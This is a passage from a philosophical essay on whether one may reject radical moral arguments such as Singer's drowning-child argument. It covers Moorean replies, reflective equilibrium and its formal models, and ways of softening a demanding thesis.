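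Comparing confidence after hearing the argument doesn't help either, because the person is still trying to decide how confident to be. Kelly concludes that one should keep whichever beliefs are most reasonable given all the evidence and arguments one has met, which he admits is close to trivial.

Kelly supports Moore by pointing to how philosophers treat principles elsewhere. For a long time many of them defined knowledge as justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described counterexamples. A man who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief about the time, but he doesn't know what time it is. Nearly everyone gave up the definition because of cases like this. The sceptic, by contrast, wants people to keep a principle about knowledge however many clear counterexamples there are. Kelly calls this hyper-methodism, and argues that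 it makes the sceptic look more dogmatic than Moore.

This reply works well against the sceptic but less well against Singer. Kelly mentions Singer among the consequentialists whom people often see as putting principles before cases, but Singer's argument begins with a case, the child in the pond. A reader who gives weight to judgments about cases has to give weight to that one too.

Kelly also believes that philosophy, unlike science, can reasonably change what we think only within strict limits. Susanna Rinard disputes this in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. Science has overturned common-sense beliefs, and every scientific argument relies on some philosophical assumptions, for example about which of two theories that fit the data deserves belief. If those assumptions can be more credible than a common-sense belief, a purely philosophical argument with equally credible premises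 could overturn one too. Rinard seems right, and if so, we can't rule out in advance that a philosophical argument could overturn beliefs of any given class.

### Signs that a belief deserves to win

McPherson offers a way to make the comparison when Kelly's rule gives no guidance. Two friends who get different totals when splitting a restaurant bill can accept the answer of the one they both know is far better at arithmetic, without finding the other's mistake. McPherson thinks Moore's argument relies on similar indirect evidence, and proposes five signs of how well supported a belief is. The table applies these signs to Moore's belief that he has hands, the claim about torture, and the case of someone who hears that bricks are mostly empty space and responds by knocking on one.

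| Sign | "I have hands" | "Torturing children for fun is wrong" | "This brick is solid all through" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Very high | Very high | High before modern physics |
| Agreement among non-philosophers | Nearly complete | Wide, though some find error theory attractive | Once wide |
| What else must change if it is false | Almost all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs | Beliefs about solidity |
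| Trusted methods of inquiry | Support the belief | Would survive either way | Support physics |
| Explanations that might discredit it | None that are credible | Many candidates | People confuse having no visible holes with having no empty space |

A belief must always be weighed against the particular argument that opposes it. Rapping on a brick is a poor answer to physics, but McPherson thinks it might once have been a good answer to a flimsy metaphysical argument. Similarly, he allows that common moral beliefs may defeat weak radical arguments, but doubts that they are secure enough to defeat serious ones.

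His main reason is in the last row. People adjust their values to suit their conduct and their position, like the ardent union leader whose opinions change after a promotion to management. Powerful people may also shape what everyone else believes. McPherson cites Gilbert Harman's suggestion that the rich and the poor tacitly compromised on a strong duty not to harm others and a weak duty to help them. Everyone gains from a ban on harm, but a strict duty to help would cost the rich a great deal and bring them little. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is a credible explanation of why keeping one's money seems so innocent, and we have no comparable explanation for the belief that Moore's pencil exists.

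### Nagel and Fantl

Thomas Nagel, in the preface to *Mortal Questions* (1979), recommends trusting problems over solutions and intuition over arguments. He says that if a knockdown argument has an intuitively unacceptable conclusion, one should assume that it probably contains a mistake one can't detect. He connects this with his view that philosophy aims to produce understanding, so it has to convince people and not just give them consistent things to say. He also thinks belief should be involuntary. The Dublin Review of Books' *Problems Problems* reports that many professional philosophers regard this side of Nagel as close to heresy.

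Nagel cautions that we may misidentify the source of an intuition. Someone who recoils from Singer's conclusion may be recoiling from the idea of condemning their parents, who were kind but gave little. Singer's conclusion is about what people ought to do, and one can accept it without thinking that everyone who falls short deserves harsh blame.

A more systematic defence of staying unmoved is Jeremy Fantl's book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). Fantl's *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies* (2024) defines being open-minded towards an argument as being willing to lower one's confidence if, after spending time on it, one finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. By this standard, merely listening politely is not enough. He then argues as follows:

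1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even when they face an argument against it that they cannot fault.
2. People who know something should do whatever that fact gives them decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence.

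Anyone who knows that a conclusion is false can work out that the argument for it is misleading, so they should sometimes disregard the argument. Fantl means this to cover disputes over global warming, vaccines and the existence of God, as well as trick arguments such as Zeno's proof that nothing moves.

The first step needs the most support. According to Gregory Stoutenburg's review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl relies on the idea that unsurprising evidence has little force. Two heads in a row hardly suggest that a coin is biased, because fair coins often land that way. Similarly, if someone who knows no statistics accepts a claim because the experts do, and then meets a statistical argument against it, we would expect her to find no mistake in the argument whether or not there is one. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes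 knowledge easier to keep.

Even if Fantl is right about amateurs, his defence works better for climate science than for ethics. In his example, the experts agree with the amateur. No comparable body of moral experts agrees that Singer is wrong, and the experiments on professional philosophers give little reason to think their training would make them reliable judges of whether he is.

Fantl also concedes that his advice is complete only for someone who can tell whether they know the argument is misleading, and he gives little guidance in his book on how to tell. Stoutenburg thinks the argument from knowledge to closed-mindedness is strong, and that anyone who finds the result too dogmatic should doubt whether people know such controversial things. Doubting this seems the better choice in most moral disputes. A person can think Singer's conclusion is probably false without claiming to know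 that it is, and in that case Fantl's argument doesn't justify ignoring Singer.

### Learned helplessness

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reached a similar position from experience. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they rejected the conclusion of a valid argument if they disliked it. Alexander thinks it is often good that people lack this skill. When he was younger he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes caused by passing planets, and who seemed to him obviously right. Then he read the critics, who also seemed obviously right, and then the replies to the critics, which persuaded him again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not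 tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and decided to believe the archaeologists.

Alexander's reasoning is sound if false claims in a field are as likely as true ones to have convincing arguments. Suppose a reader gives a claim a credence of 0.05, then finds no flaw in an argument for it, and that 90% of true claims in the field have such an argument. If 90% of false ones do too, the reader's credence should stay at 0.05. If 30% do, it should rise to about 0.14, and if only 1% do, to about 0.83. For an outsider, ancient history may be like the first case, while a carefully checked proof in mathematics is more like the last. Moral philosophy is presumably somewhere in between, so a good argument for a radical conclusion should usually make people a little more confident in it, even when it shouldn't convince them.

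Alexander limits helplessness to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects.

In June 2026 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell called people who trust arguments too much "easy dupes" and people who resist them too much "dogmatists". He thinks gut feelings often carry information that is hard to put into an explicit argument, which is a reason not to be a dupe. But he does not count weirdness by itself as an objection to helping shrimp, for example, and he takes more seriously an intuition that an act is atrocious. He recommends letting neither abstract argument nor common sense completely control what one does.

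### The slaveholder's reply

The obvious objection is that a slaveholder could have used the same reasoning against an abolitionist's argument. He could have said that he was more certain of his right to own slaves than of any premise against it, so the argument must contain a mistake he was not clever enough to find.

Fantl can reply that the slaveholder did not know he had this right, since nobody can know something false. That is true, but it would not have helped the slaveholder, who thought he knew. Kelly can reply that the slaveholder's belief was not the most reasonable one given his evidence, however confident he was. This reply is better, but Kelly would still need to explain why the belief was unreasonable.

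McPherson's signs do much to distinguish the slaveholder from Moore, with whom he had little in common besides certainty. The slaveholder's livelihood depended on the belief he was defending, which he could have recognised at the time as a reason for suspicion. He could claim wide agreement only by leaving out the people he enslaved. Abolishing slavery would have upset his way of life, but it would not have required him to doubt his senses or his ordinary ways of finding things out.

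The other side can use Moore's method too. In a speech in Rochester, New York, in 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, refused to argue that slavery was wrong. He said that everyone knew it would be wrong to enslave them, and that he had better uses for his time than proving it. He was more certain that slavery was wrong than of anything its defenders might say, and he was right. Its defenders had arguments, including ones from Scripture and Aristotle, and a listener who accepted every argument he couldn't refute might have ended up believing that slavery was justified.

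These replies do not fully answer the objection. A poor farmer in ancient Greece who owned no slaves and had never heard anyone condemn slavery would have got little warning from McPherson's signs, because he had no profit to protect and almost everyone he respected agreed with him. If he met one good argument against slavery and dismissed it, he may have been reasonable, but he was still badly wrong. No rule for weighing arguments against convictions could have guaranteed him the right answer, but he would have done better to let the argument lower his confidence somewhat and to keep thinking about it.

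### Legitimate and dogmatic refusals

Rejecting an argument before finding its flaw is more legitimate when the person has grounds for rejecting the conclusion that would still hold up after they learned where their conviction came from. It is also more legitimate when a flaw would be hard to find, for example because the argument is long or depends on infinite quantities or another subject where intelligent people regularly make mistakes. Someone who can't find a flaw in a three-step argument about everyday matters has less justification for rejecting it.

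If they lower their credence in a premise, they must also keep it lower when the premise appears in other arguments. A dogmatist doubts the premise only when it supports a conclusion they want to avoid. Someone who rejects Singer's conclusion because they doubt that aid works should be equally doubtful when their own government wants credit for its aid budget.

Finally, a person who rejects an argument before finding its flaw should stay open to further evidence. One unrefuted argument may deserve only a small change in credence, but several arguments from independent premises deserve a larger one. Someone who would give the same answer to every argument isn't weighing them. Chappell finds that his students' reasoning is most transparently self-serving about charity and meat, where they feel they have to defend what they already do. He suggests that they would think more honestly if they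 felt free to admit that they fall short.

Someone who justifiably rejects an argument before finding its flaw does not yet know what to accept in its place, because that depends on what the flaw is. If Singer's conclusion is false because aid does not work, people may owe aid agencies nothing, but if it is false because his principle ignores some limit on sacrifice, they may still owe a tenth of their income, or half.

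## How does reflective equilibrium decide what to give up?

Someone who rejects Singer's conclusion without knowing which premise is false has beliefs that won't fit together until they change at least one. The usual method for doing this comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting their moral judgments and principles to each other until the two agree, and the process goes by the same name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and people use it even more often than they endorse it. A philosopher who revises a principle because of a counterexample is probably using it, and so is one who keeps the principle and accepts the counterintuitive result.

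### The steps

Rawls starts with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. He discards judgments that people make hesitantly. Considered judgments may be about particular cases or more general, like the judgment that racial discrimination is unjust.

Applied strictly, the filter against self-interested judgments would remove the judgment that people may keep most of an ordinary salary, since nearly everyone who makes it has a salary to keep. Singer's conclusion would then lose a major obstacle before anyone compared principles. One way to avoid this is to ask about a case like Timmerman's Lisa, where readers lose nothing whichever answer they give. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected to filtering out hesitant judgments, arguing that a judgment's weakness is no reason to dismiss it at the outset. Someone who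 feels only vaguely that they should do more for distant strangers might later find a principle that supports the feeling.

Next, one looks for principles that would explain the judgments and works out what each principle implies about other cases. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, one can change either. Rawls treats even the firmest judgments as only "provisional fixed points".

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best match their starting judgments and corrects those judgments only slightly. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which the person considers every plausible principle and the arguments for and against each. He doubted that anyone could do this completely, and he compared his own theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals.

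Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium, stressed background theories about subjects other than the one in dispute. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022) gives the example of theories about what a person is. Rawls assumed that people are separate in a way that prevents a benefit to one from compensating for a harm to another. Parfit thought the boundaries between people matter less, which makes it easier to accept that a stranger's gain can make up for a donor's loss. Daniels required a background theory to have some support apart from the judgments that the principle is meant to explain. A critic of Singer might say that people are entitled to pursue their own projects, but if the critic's only reason is that people may keep their salaries, the critic has just repeated the judgment.

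Philosophers also disagree about how much a judgment should count just because someone started with it. Michael DePaul contrasts a conservative form of the method with a radical one, in which a person may end up with moral beliefs that have little connection to their old ones, as when someone converts to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. DePaul took the conservative form to be dominant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Rawls closer to the radical one, because Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. Catherine Elgin takes a position in between, presuming in favour of starting judgments but letting other considerations override them. "Radical" here describes how far someone's beliefs move, so it would also apply to a person who was brought up to give away nearly everything and converted to the view that a tenth is enough.

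### The drowning child, step by step

Suppose that two people, Ruth and Tomas, both begin with these four judgments:

1. A passer-by must save the child in the pond, even if it ruins her clothes.
2. How far away a victim is makes no moral difference.
3. Someone who has spent years rescuing others at great cost may eventually stop, even if more people need her.
4. People on ordinary salaries may keep nearly all of their money.

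Singer's principle explains judgments 1 and 2 but conflicts with 3 and 4. A limited principle says that we ought to prevent serious harm until our total sacrifice over a lifetime becomes very large. This explains the first three judgments but still conflicts with judgment 4, because most people on ordinary salaries have sacrificed very little.

Ruth and Tomas therefore both give up judgment 4, which they already distrusted because they profit from it. They disagree about judgment 3. Ruth can't think of a reason why the next victim should have a weaker claim because the rescuer has already helped other people. She suspects that she sides with the exhausted rescuer only because the rescuer is easier to picture than the victims, so she gives up judgment 3 and accepts Singer's principle. Tomas is more certain of judgment 3 than of any principle. He also agrees with Rawls that one person's gain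 does not simply make up for another's loss, which he came to believe while thinking about punishment. He adopts the limited principle and starts giving away a third of his income.

Ruth and Tomas have both followed every step of the method, and both have consistent views. Ruth has reached a radical conclusion and Tomas a rival moderate thesis, though his is far more demanding than what most people believe. Brian Berkey, who has applied the method to this question in detail, thinks the method supports moderates less than they suppose.

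T. M. Scanlon recommends that people in this position find where they diverged and ask whether one of them made the better decision there. Ruth could ask whether she would feel differently about judgment 3 if the rescuer were her daughter. Tomas could try to say how large a sacrifice is enough. If both decisions still seem sound, Scanlon would allow that the two views may be equally justified. But they can't both be true, since Tomas thinks a donor may stop at a point where Ruth thinks the donor must go on.

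### Putting numbers on it

Ruth and Tomas never said how much a simple principle was worth to them compared with keeping a judgment. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model in which one has to say. The model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of sentences serving as principles. Each combination of commitments and theory gets three scores:

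- Account (A) measures fit. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person has not accepted.
- Systematicity (S) measures simplicity. It is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- Faithfulness (F) falls when the person denies or drops a commitment they started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is Z = w<sub>A</sub>A + w<sub>S</sub>S + w<sub>F</sub>F, where the weights add up to 1. The computer picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes.

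In one simulated example, sentence P implies a, b and c and rules out d, while sentence Q implies c, d and e and rules out b. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, a person who starts with Q, a, b and c ends up dropping Q, which contradicts b, and adopting P as the only principle, which seems sensible. But a person who starts with a, b, c, d and e also gives up two of these commitments, even though all five are consistent, because of the preference for simplicity. No single principle covers all five, so the person either adopts P and abandons d and e, or adopts Q and abandons a and b. The two results score equally well, and the computer chooses between them at random.

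Changing the weights can change the result. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, ran the model twice from the same four commitments. With weights of about 0.26 for account, 0.62 for systematicity and 0.12 for faithfulness, it reached a single principle. With weights of 0.43, 0.13 and 0.44, it reached two principles and stayed closer to the initial commitments.

To see how this applies to softening, suppose a topic consists of ten sentences: six verdicts about rescue and giving, Singer's principle, and three principles that make up a moderate view. A reader starts with the six verdicts. Singer's principle settles all ten sentences by itself but reverses three of the verdicts. The three moderate principles together also settle all ten and preserve every verdict.

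If the reader accepts everything the chosen theory implies, both views score 1 for account. The model computes systematicity by taking the number of principles minus one, dividing it by the number of sentences the theory settles, squaring the result and subtracting it from 1. Singer's view therefore scores 1 and the moderate view 1 − (2/10)² = 0.96. Faithfulness works similarly, so Singer's view scores 1 − (3/10)² = 0.91 and the moderate view scores 1. Freivogel's two sets of weights then give these totals:

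| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Singer's view | Moderate view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| 0.43, 0.13, 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.995 |

Singer's view beats the moderate one whenever systematicity has more than 2.25 times the weight of faithfulness. The logic of the case doesn't settle whether systematicity should have that much weight.

The model also ignores how firm commitments are and how complicated principles are. Giving up the duty to save the child therefore counts against a position no more than giving up a hunch, although Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for firmness would be easy to add. And because the model only counts principles, a moderate could join all three with "and", call the result one principle, and score as well for simplicity as Singer. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles off the list of sentences,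 but then someone has to decide beforehand which exceptions make a principle too complicated. People often disagree about this when one of them proposes a softened version.

### Tests of the model

Ruth and Tomas ended in different places. To estimate how common this is, Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on thousands of randomly generated topics with seven sentences each. He looked mainly at full equilibria, which have the best possible total score and a theory that implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, about 77% led to only one. But when two people had different starting points on the same topic and each reached a single full equilibrium, they reached the same one only about 27% of the time.

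The process brought people closer together. Only 7% of pairs had compatible commitments at the start, but 31% of the resulting pairs of equilibria were compatible. In a further test on 30 topics, Freivogel tried every possible starting point. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. Yet on every topic, each sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. The method therefore rules out most combinations of beliefs, but a person can still defend almost any single claim by choosing the right starting point.

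These results concern random sentences, and real moral disputes involve far more than seven sentences. A larger list would probably leave more room for disagreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach one.

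Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four variants of the original model and found that none was best in every respect. In the two variants that do not square the penalties, the highest-scoring result keeps every starting commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account. If account has more weight, the highest-scoring result fits the theory perfectly, whatever the person has to give up. A small difference in how much someone values their old opinions could therefore decide whether they revise any of them.

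### Is a simpler theory likelier to be true?

Someone who gives simplicity a lot of weight ought to have a reason for it. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural reason is available only to moral realists. He uses "realist" broadly, for anyone who thinks there are moral truths in a demanding sense, even if those truths depend on human minds.

Zhao begins with two students who hand in identical essays. They may have written them separately, but they much more likely worked together, because a single cause would make the match unsurprising. He applies the same reasoning to ethics. Most people think it is wrong to injure someone, to break a promise and to fail to return a kindness. Pluralists hold that these are separate duties with nothing deeper in common. The rival view is that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes all three acts wrong.

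If each of n possible duties may or may not be real, pluralism allows 2ⁿ sets of duties. The single-principle view holds that exactly one feature matters, so with m candidate features it allows only m possibilities. With 20 possible duties and 10 features, pluralism allows 1,048,576 possibilities and the single-principle view allows 10. The actual duties are therefore much less surprising if a single principle explains them. This makes the single principle more likely to be true, unless pluralism was far more plausible to begin with.

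The argument so far assumes that we know what our duties are and that the principle fits them all. When Zhao relaxes both assumptions, the result depends on how reliable our judgments are. Suppose the best single principle contradicts three of our 20 judgments. If each judgment has a 20% chance of being mistaken, the single-principle view still makes our judgments about 19 times as likely as pluralism does. If each has a 1% chance, pluralism makes them about 11 times as likely as the single-principle view does. Zhao notes that this helps explain why W. D. Ross, who thought our basic duties were self-evident, stayed close to common sense, while Huemer, who thinks many intuitions are unreliable, is willing to revise a great deal.

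The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because it treats all of the pluralist's 2ⁿ possibilities as equally likely. Few pluralists would agree that injuring people is as likely to be permissible as wrong. If a pluralist thought each of the 20 duties had a 90% chance of being real, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were real would be about 12%. The argument works best against a pluralist who has no idea why we have the duties we do.

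Zhao considers three reasons an anti-realist might give for preferring simple moral theories. The first is that they are easier to use, but he replies that people make most everyday moral judgments without effort, while working out what utilitarianism implies can take a lot of calculation. The second is Shelly Kagan's rule that we should reject a moral distinction unless a more general one explains it. Zhao answers that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that most people are less sure of Kagan's rule than they are that drowning someone is worse than letting them drown. The third is that a philosopher may simply like tidy theories, but Zhao thinks it would be strange to condemn other people on the basis of a taste they don't share. He concludes that if realism is false, moral philosophy may have to leave everything roughly as it is.

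Singer's argument is less vulnerable to this objection than a complete moral system would be. Zhao accepts that anti-realists may have to revise a judgment that depends on a distinction they don't endorse on reflection. Whether or not there are moral truths, this applies to someone who agrees that distance is irrelevant but gives only to nearby victims.

### Coherent but terrible

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have objected that a person who starts with bad enough considered judgments could follow Rawls's method perfectly and end up believing that they should kill people at random.

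Yuri Cath replies that a person with only one or two terrible judgments would discard them once they conflicted with everything else. For such judgments to survive, the person's whole outlook would have to be warped, and Cath doubts that someone like that is being unreasonable as well as badly wrong. This reply limits the problem to such people, but they could still harm others. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more. They hold that coherence can strengthen the credibility of our starting judgments but cannot create it, so those judgments must have some credibility of their own. They admit that people can be mistaken about whether theirs do.

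In 2017 Eric Schwitzgebel imagined two alien societies that use reflective equilibrium and, he stipulates, reach the wrong moral conclusions. The Knobheads grow bony knobs on their foreheads from the age of five and are very proud of them. They kill the five percent of children who never grow one. Some of their philosophers know of correct principles that forbid the killing, but the Knobheads are so committed to it that they change the principles instead. The Hedons begin with roughly human views about what makes a life good. After reflection, they adopt hedonistic utilitarianism for its elegance and decide to destroy themselves and turn their planet into a paradise for happy cows.

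The Knobheads were too attached to a judgment they should have given up. Giving simplicity more weight might have saved their children, but it would have made things worse for the Hedons, who gave up a judgment they should have kept, so no single weighting is safe for everyone. Schwitzgebel thinks reflective equilibrium works only if our stronger commitments are normally our better ones. He still considers it the best way to do ethics, but worries that we may be no luckier than the Knobheads.

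### Is the method too conservative?

In 1974 Singer objected that Rawls's method gives too much weight to what people already think. He distrusted the origins of our judgments about cases, so he suggested that we might do better to forget them and start again from moral axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested this charge on the formal model. He compared it with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds a minimal set of axioms for the starting commitments. The other keeps all the commitments unless they are inconsistent, in which case it drops one at random. Depending on the weights, the model did better or worse than these procedures, for example at moving away from the starting point and removing inconsistencies. It generally did well when account and systematicity had a lot of weight. So the method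 need not be conservative, but people can choose to use it conservatively.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can also accept Singer's suspicions about where our judgments come from, add them to the background theories, and revise the suspect judgments accordingly. Singer finds this reply close to vacuous, because a method that can accommodate every criticism gives no guidance. Scanlon largely agrees, but thinks the method still forbids declaring a whole class of judgments justified, or discarding one, before comparing it with the rest. This rules out both Singer's proposal to forget all our judgments about cases and the treatment of common sense as beyond challenge.

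### Practical equilibrium

In a 2010 paper in *Mind*, Ben Eggleston proposed a variation on reflective equilibrium called practical equilibrium. In reflective equilibrium, a theory loses support when it contradicts someone's intuitions. Eggleston also gives weight to whether having those intuitions is good by the theory's own standards. If those standards concern results, the answer depends on the effects of having the intuitions.

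McCloskey's sheriff case relies on the intuition that it is always wrong to frame an innocent man. Officials who feel certain of this will probably do less harm than officials who calculate the consequences, so a utilitarian can approve of their having the intuition even if it is false in some rare case. Eggleston thinks this approval counts in utilitarianism's favour and partly makes up for the theory's conflict with the intuition.

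Something similar might apply to giving. Suppose that people who believe they may stop at a tenth of their income keep giving for decades, while people who believe they must give nearly everything soon give up. A utilitarian could then approve of the milder belief while still thinking it false. This would make utilitarianism easier to accept for someone who wants to keep that belief. But it would not show that a tenth is all anyone owes, because a belief can be useful without being true. Someone whose only aim is to find out what people owe therefore has little reason to give weight to its usefulness.

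### Whether to soften

Reflective equilibrium rules out some ways of softening a thesis. Someone who rejects Singer's principle and holds that people owe only a tenth needs another principle to explain why one must save the child. They also need a reason to believe that principle besides the comfortable answer it gives about money. Many casual compromises would fail this test, though Tomas's view might pass.

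When a radical view and a softened one are both coherent, the choice between them depends on how reliable the disputed judgments are and how simple we expect morality to be. People can follow the method faithfully and still disagree about both, but they can check how much their conclusion depends on these assumptions. If the method favors Singer's view only when simplicity counts for several times as much as keeping one's old judgments, they should be less confident in it than if the method favors it under almost any weighting. The same applies to a moderate view that the method favors only when nearly every starting judgment is protected from revision.

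## How can a thesis be softened, and is the softer version likelier to be true?

One way to soften a radical thesis is to weaken it to a claim that follows from it, such as "give at least a tenth". Such a weakening is always at least as likely to be true as the radical thesis. Another way is to replace the thesis with a rival moderate thesis that contradicts it, such as "give a tenth, and you owe no more", which may be either more or less likely to be true than the radical thesis.

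### Singer's two principles

Singer gave his principle in a strong and a moderate version:

- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Moderate:** if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

The moderate principle is weaker than the strong one. It requires us to save a life when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, and the strong principle already requires this, because a morally insignificant sacrifice isn't comparable to a life. The two principles differ when the sacrifice is significant but much smaller than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a pianist could save a stranger by giving up the piano for good. The strong principle requires her to give it up, unless her playing is comparable in importance to a life. The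 moderate principle doesn't require this, but it doesn't imply that she may keep playing either.

Singer thinks the strong version is correct. He included the moderate one only to show that even a "surely undeniable" principle would require a great change in how people live. He gives little argument for the strong version beyond saying that he sees no good reason to hold the moderate one instead. That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks duty stops at significant sacrifices, because they need a reason for the limit. But it doesn't give someone who accepts the moderate principle, and is undecided about whether duty requires more, a reason to accept the strong one.

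The moderate version would still require a lot. Singer thinks it is wrong to buy new clothes to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving, and a large part of ordinary spending is like this, so he expected the consumer society to shrink. He did see a limit to how much a country should give. If it gave away 40% of its national product, its economy might shrink by more than 37.5%, and it would then be giving less than 25% of what it would otherwise have produced. He called the question academic, since Western societies generally considered giving 1% acceptable.

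Singer, in his moderate principle, left readers to decide for themselves what is morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur replied that someone could think being fashionably dressed is morally significant, and Singer agreed that such a person need not be obviously irrational. Singer therefore came to think the moderate principle too weak. The strong principle is harder to escape this way, because one would have to believe that dressing well is about as important as a life.

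The moderate principle is nearly as demanding as the strong one if one applies it to each gift separately. Someone on a good salary can give $50 without losing anything significant. The same is true of the next $50, but after 600 such gifts they have given $30,000. The *Study Guide* compares this to losing one second of life, which is trivial, although losing enough seconds means losing one's whole life. It recommends asking whether a sacrifice belongs to a pattern that adds up to something significant. People may then keep their most important projects, though they might have to halve what they spend on an expensive hobby if they could still get most of the enjoyment from it.

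This reading comes close to the philosopher Richard Miller's Principle of Sympathy, which the *Study Guide* quotes. Miller thinks people ought to respond to others' needs up to the point where any greater concern would carry a significant risk of making their own lives worse. He adds that their concern "need not be any more demanding than this". That limit makes his principle conflict with Singer's strong principle, whereas the moderate principle, without such a limit, is compatible with the strong one.

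### Other ways to soften a thesis

One way to soften a thesis is to make it require less, as Singer's moderate principle does compared with his strong one. Another is to restrict the cases it covers. Aksel Sterri and Ole Martin Moen try to explain why we might have demanding duties in emergencies, such as a child drowning nearby, without having them towards everyone in constant need. On their view, people informally insure each other against emergencies. Each of us agrees to help because we would want help ourselves, and since emergencies are rare, nobody has to give up much.

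The *Study Guide* objects that the mutual insurance account leaves out people who could never return the favour, such as a drowning paraplegic, whom we still ought to rescue. A defender could say that parents would insist on cover for their children, but then a child's claim to rescue would depend on having parents in the scheme. The guide also objects that mutual insurance is the wrong reason to save a child. In its example, robots that want paperclips will free our feet from railway tracks if we fetch their paperclips out of puddles. If Sterri and Moen are right, we have the same kind of reason to save a drowning child as to fetch a paperclip. This second objection seems to show that insurance can't be the whole explanation, though there might be a better reason to treat emergencies differently.

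Another way to soften a thesis is to treat a decisive reason as one reason among others. Immanuel Kant thought duties could never conflict, but W. D. Ross held that we have "prima facie" duties, which can conflict, and that what we ought to do overall depends on which duty is weightier in the circumstances. A duty to meet a friend for lunch might give way to a duty to take an injured stranger to hospital. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, philosophers disagree about what happens to the duty that gives way. Some think it was only a guide to your real duty. Others think it still has some force, so you would owe your friend an apology.

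This kind of softening leaves open how much the thesis still requires, because a reason that can be outweighed may almost never be outweighed in practice. Someone who accepts only that there is a strong reason to save distant lives still has to say what outweighs that reason when they could buy a new car or spend the money on saving lives.

A rule with a threshold applies until the consequences of obeying it become too bad. An absolutist thinks one may never torture an innocent person, even to save a million people from a hidden nuclear bomb. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one person to save two others but allow it to save a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold from one that rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. With either kind, critics ask why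 the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred.

Thresholds can also make an ordinary view more demanding. Most people think they are allowed to put their own projects first. If that permission ends when the consequences for others are bad enough, they may owe others much more than they expected.

Finally, one can accept a thesis in principle and postpone acting on it. In *The Meat Eaters*, McMahan (2010) asks whether we should end predation if we could do so without doing much harm, by replacing carnivorous species with herbivorous ones or altering the carnivores' genes. He is inclined to think we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, provided this did not cause more harm than it prevented. But he thinks it would be unwise to try now, because we know too little about the effects. Without predators, herbivores might multiply until they starved or died of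 disease, which could be worse than being eaten.

McMahan still thinks people should stop eating factory-farmed meat now and work out which values should guide decisions about intervening before they have to make them. He also states what would have to change before intervening made sense, so readers can see that he has not abandoned the idea.

Most of these methods can produce either a weakening or a rival, depending on what one adds:

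| Method | Follows from the radical thesis | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for less | Give at least a tenth | Give a tenth, and you owe no more |
| Restrict the scope | Rescue people in emergencies | Rescue people only in emergencies |
| Treat it as one reason among others | There is a reason to keep each promise | Other reasons sometimes outweigh it |
| Add a threshold | Never torture someone to save two lives | You may torture someone to save a thousand |
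| Postpone it | End predation once it is safe to do so | Leave predators alone even then |

### Replacing duties with degrees

A more thorough change is to stop talking about duty. Maximizing consequentialism holds that an act is wrong unless it does at least as much good as any alternative, so if you could save a hundred people and you save ninety-nine, you act wrongly, just as you would if you saved nobody. Satisficing consequentialism holds that an act is right if it does enough good. If saving fifty people is enough, then saving fifty is right and saving forty-nine is wrong, although the difference is one life, the same as between ninety-nine and a hundred.

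Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, rejects both lines. For a consequentialist, an act's rightness depends on how much good it does compared with the alternatives, which is a matter of degree. He therefore thinks consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that come in degrees. On this scalar view, giving more is better than giving less, but no particular amount is a duty.

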